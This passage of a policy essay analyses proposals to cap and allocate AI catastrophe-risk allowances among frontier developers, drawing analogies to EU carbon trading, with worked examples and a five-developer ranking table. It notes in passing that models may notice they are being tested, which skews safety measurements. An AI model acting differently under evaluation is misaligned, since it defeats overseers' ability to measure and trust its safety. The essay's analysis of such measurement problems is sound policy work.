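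*Don't rely on a race to the top* makes a similar case for "lifting up the floor". It notes that Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, a long delay if developers are competing on safety.

### Risks don't add up like tonnes

A tonne of carbon dioxide from a Polish kiln warms the climate as much as one from a Spanish kiln, so officials can add the two together. *CENTRY* (2026) treats risk in much the same way within a single AI system. Datasets, hardware and models each get a risk budget, and the three add up to the system's total, but the risks of different companies are harder to add up.

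Suppose ten developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. But if all ten use the same training method, and it fails either for everyone or for no one, the chance is 1 percent. In that case, taking the allowances away from nine of them would not reduce the risk.

Risks can also compound. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that people could use two models with slightly different abilities together to do more harm than either could alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists describing risk in a way that is comparable and also reflects what accumulates across the whole industry as an unsolved problem.

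For misuse risks, Anterola and colleagues suggest expected harm as the common unit. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that one succeeds and the harm if it does. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success does $5 million in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm is $225 million a year, so the model has added $125 million.

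The inputs are very uncertain. The starting estimate of global cybercrime costs is $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

Governments also can't check at the end of the year whether a developer stayed within its allowance. Meter readings show whether a plant emitted too much, but a developer that took a 5 percent chance of disaster will most likely see nothing happen, just like one that took a 0.1 percent chance. The AI Futures Project therefore wants assessors with the same access as employees to estimate each company's risk in advance, and would use a weighted average of their estimates. If three assessors with equal weight estimated 0.2, 1 and 6 percent a month, the average would be 2.4 percent, and the one high estimate would have put the company over a 1 percent ceiling.

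Assessors who know only which of two developers is safer can't tell when either has used up its allowance. To enforce the allowances, they would have to measure each developer's risk in percent, and then they could hold each developer to a limit without ranking them.

### A hypothetical with five developers

Suppose five developers take the same safety test, and the government divides the accepted risk by rank in shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent. The first two columns of figures show the outcome with a perfect test. The last two show the outcome when the test overstates A's failure rate by half a percentage point and measures the other four developers' rates correctly.

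| Developer | True failure rate | Share by true rank | Measured failure rate | Share by measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 percent | 35 percent | 4.5 percent | 5 percent |
| B | 4.1 percent | 25 percent | 4.1 percent | 35 percent |
| C | 4.2 percent | 20 percent | 4.2 percent | 25 percent |
| D | 4.3 percent | 15 percent | 4.3 percent | 20 percent |
| E | 4.4 percent | 5 percent | 4.4 percent | 15 percent |

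The safest developer loses six-sevenths of its allowance, and the least safe now has three times as much as the safest. Chance alone could cause this, because with 1,000 test runs the standard error of a 4 percent failure rate is about 0.6 percentage points, larger than the error in the table. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points, half the gap between adjacent ranks, would take around 150,000 runs per developer. More runs would not fix errors that come from the test itself, such as models noticing that they are being tested.

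The same error would matter much less under the EU's own method. If the best developer's figure set the benchmark for everyone, the error would move it from 4.0 to 4.1, loosening the standard for all five by 2.5 percent. Allowances shared in inverse proportion to failure rates would also be stable, with A's share falling from 21.0 to 19.1 percent. Allocating by rank is less stable because it turns small differences in score into large differences in allowance.

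Developers would also compete for each place in the ranking. Plants making the same product all gained from a high benchmark, but under ranking each developer gains when a rival drops below it. This rivalry might expose false claims, but it would also lead to lawsuits and give developers a reason not to share safety techniques that would help a rival overtake them.

The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their AI safe, and warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. A limit on computing power that applies equally to everyone makes favouritism easier to spot.

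### What if nobody can sell an allowance?

A plant owner who cuts a tonne of emissions saves about €80 whether or not the plant has allowances to spare. If risk allowances could not be sold, a developer that already had more than it needed would gain nothing that year by halving its risk. Only a developer at its limit would gain, because being safer would let it do more.

Rank would provide some incentive of its own, because a developer that moves up gets a larger allowance next time. That incentive would be uneven. E could triple its share by getting just below D's failure rate, while A could cut its rate from 4.0 to 1.0 percent and gain nothing, since it is already first.

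Trading would give every developer a reason to become safer. It would also make the ranking matter less. Under the independence property, the allowances should end up with the same companies whoever got them first, so rank would mainly determine which companies gained financially.

Trading would tend to move allowances to the developers whose risk the assessors had underestimated most, a danger that carbon markets mostly avoid. Suppose assessors put D's risk at 0.05 points per training run when it is really 0.20, and correctly put everyone else's at 0.10. D can do twice as many runs per allowance as its rivals, so it can outbid them. If it buys 0.20 points, it can do four runs, which add 0.80 points of real risk.

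Risk can be priced without dividing it into allowances. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would charge more interest to a developer they considered dangerous. A proposal in Lawfare would make AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could pay, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. Neither would do much about a catastrophe that left no one able to collect the money.

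### "Our rivals abroad won't stop"

The EU's carbon leakage list came to cover almost all industrial emissions, and AI developers can already make a similar claim about competition. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors. Such provisions may let a company relax its precautions if a rival's are weaker.

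Clauses that let a developer loosen its safeguards because of a rival can become broader over time. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Under its 2024 version, Anthropic could do so if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI added a similar clause in 2025, but promised to announce any change and to stay more protective than the rival.

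The reasoning is that another risky model adds little risk if a similar one is already available. Williams and colleagues reply that some harms, such as dangerous health advice, grow with the number of users, and that a company can't easily tell how good a rival's protections are. Small relaxations of protections can also add up unnoticed.

The AI Futures Project would loosen its ceiling if China sped up. But it expects slower American development to slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. It estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Carbon leakage has the opposite effect, since closing a Spanish kiln gives foreign kilns more customers.

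A regulator could limit the damage from such claims by refusing to consider them company by company. If the evidence about foreign rivals were good enough, the regulator could raise the total for everyone for a fixed period, then restore the old one. An international total would avoid the problem, but governments would then have to divide it between countries. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the plan to cap robots and computing hardware, predicts that this division would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

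### A standard that falls behind

Because the EU limited how fast its benchmarks could fall, the coke benchmark was still about 50 percent above the best plants' average in 2021. AI changes faster than coke production. Suppose the best developer halved its failure rate from 4.0 to 2.0 percent in one year. If the law let the safety standard tighten by at most 2.5 percent a year, the EU's present limit, the standard would fall only to 3.9 percent.

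The EU's limits protected plants that could not be rebuilt quickly. Developers can change some safeguards much faster, so a regulator could drop the limit on tightening and give a few months' notice instead. The regulator might keep a limit on loosening, in case the best developer got worse.

### Where ranking could still help

The best argument for ranking is that comparisons are easier than absolute measurements, which Williams and colleagues say is generally true of risk. Two assessors might disagree by a factor of ten about the chance that a company loses control of its models, and still agree on which of two companies has better security. A pass mark alone also gives companies no reason to exceed it, while a reward for doing better could persuade a company to spend more on safety when its rivals don't.

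A scheme could keep much of this benefit without giving out shares by rank. The government would cap something it can count, such as computing power for large training runs, and require every developer to meet an absolute minimum standard of safety. A developer that failed would get no permits, and its share would lapse instead of going to the others. If every developer failed, none could go ahead.

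Developers that passed would face Christoph's risk multiplier. In the five-developer example, suppose the pass mark is a failure rate of 5.0 percent and the multiplier is a developer's rate divided by 5.0. A's multiplier should be 0.80, so a run of 100 units would take 80 permits. With the measurement error it would be 0.90, and the run would take 90. A would need ten more permits because of the error, rather than losing most of its right to operate. A small error could still decide whether a developer near the pass mark passes, so the regulator should test those developers more heavily.

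A serious weakness of this scheme is that capping computing power does not cap risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains that rules about how companies use computing power fix how long development takes, and let the risk depend on how productive safety research turns out to be. Under a ceiling on risk, the delay varies instead.

Without further safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Companies would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if they put all their computing power into safety. If the research were half as productive as assumed, it would take at least 34 months, longer than the 30 that the scenario allows before a rival catches up. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government that promised a low risk and a short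 delay might not be able to deliver both.

A regulator could hold back some permits to allow for this uncertainty and for flaws that several developers share, but it would have to guess how many.
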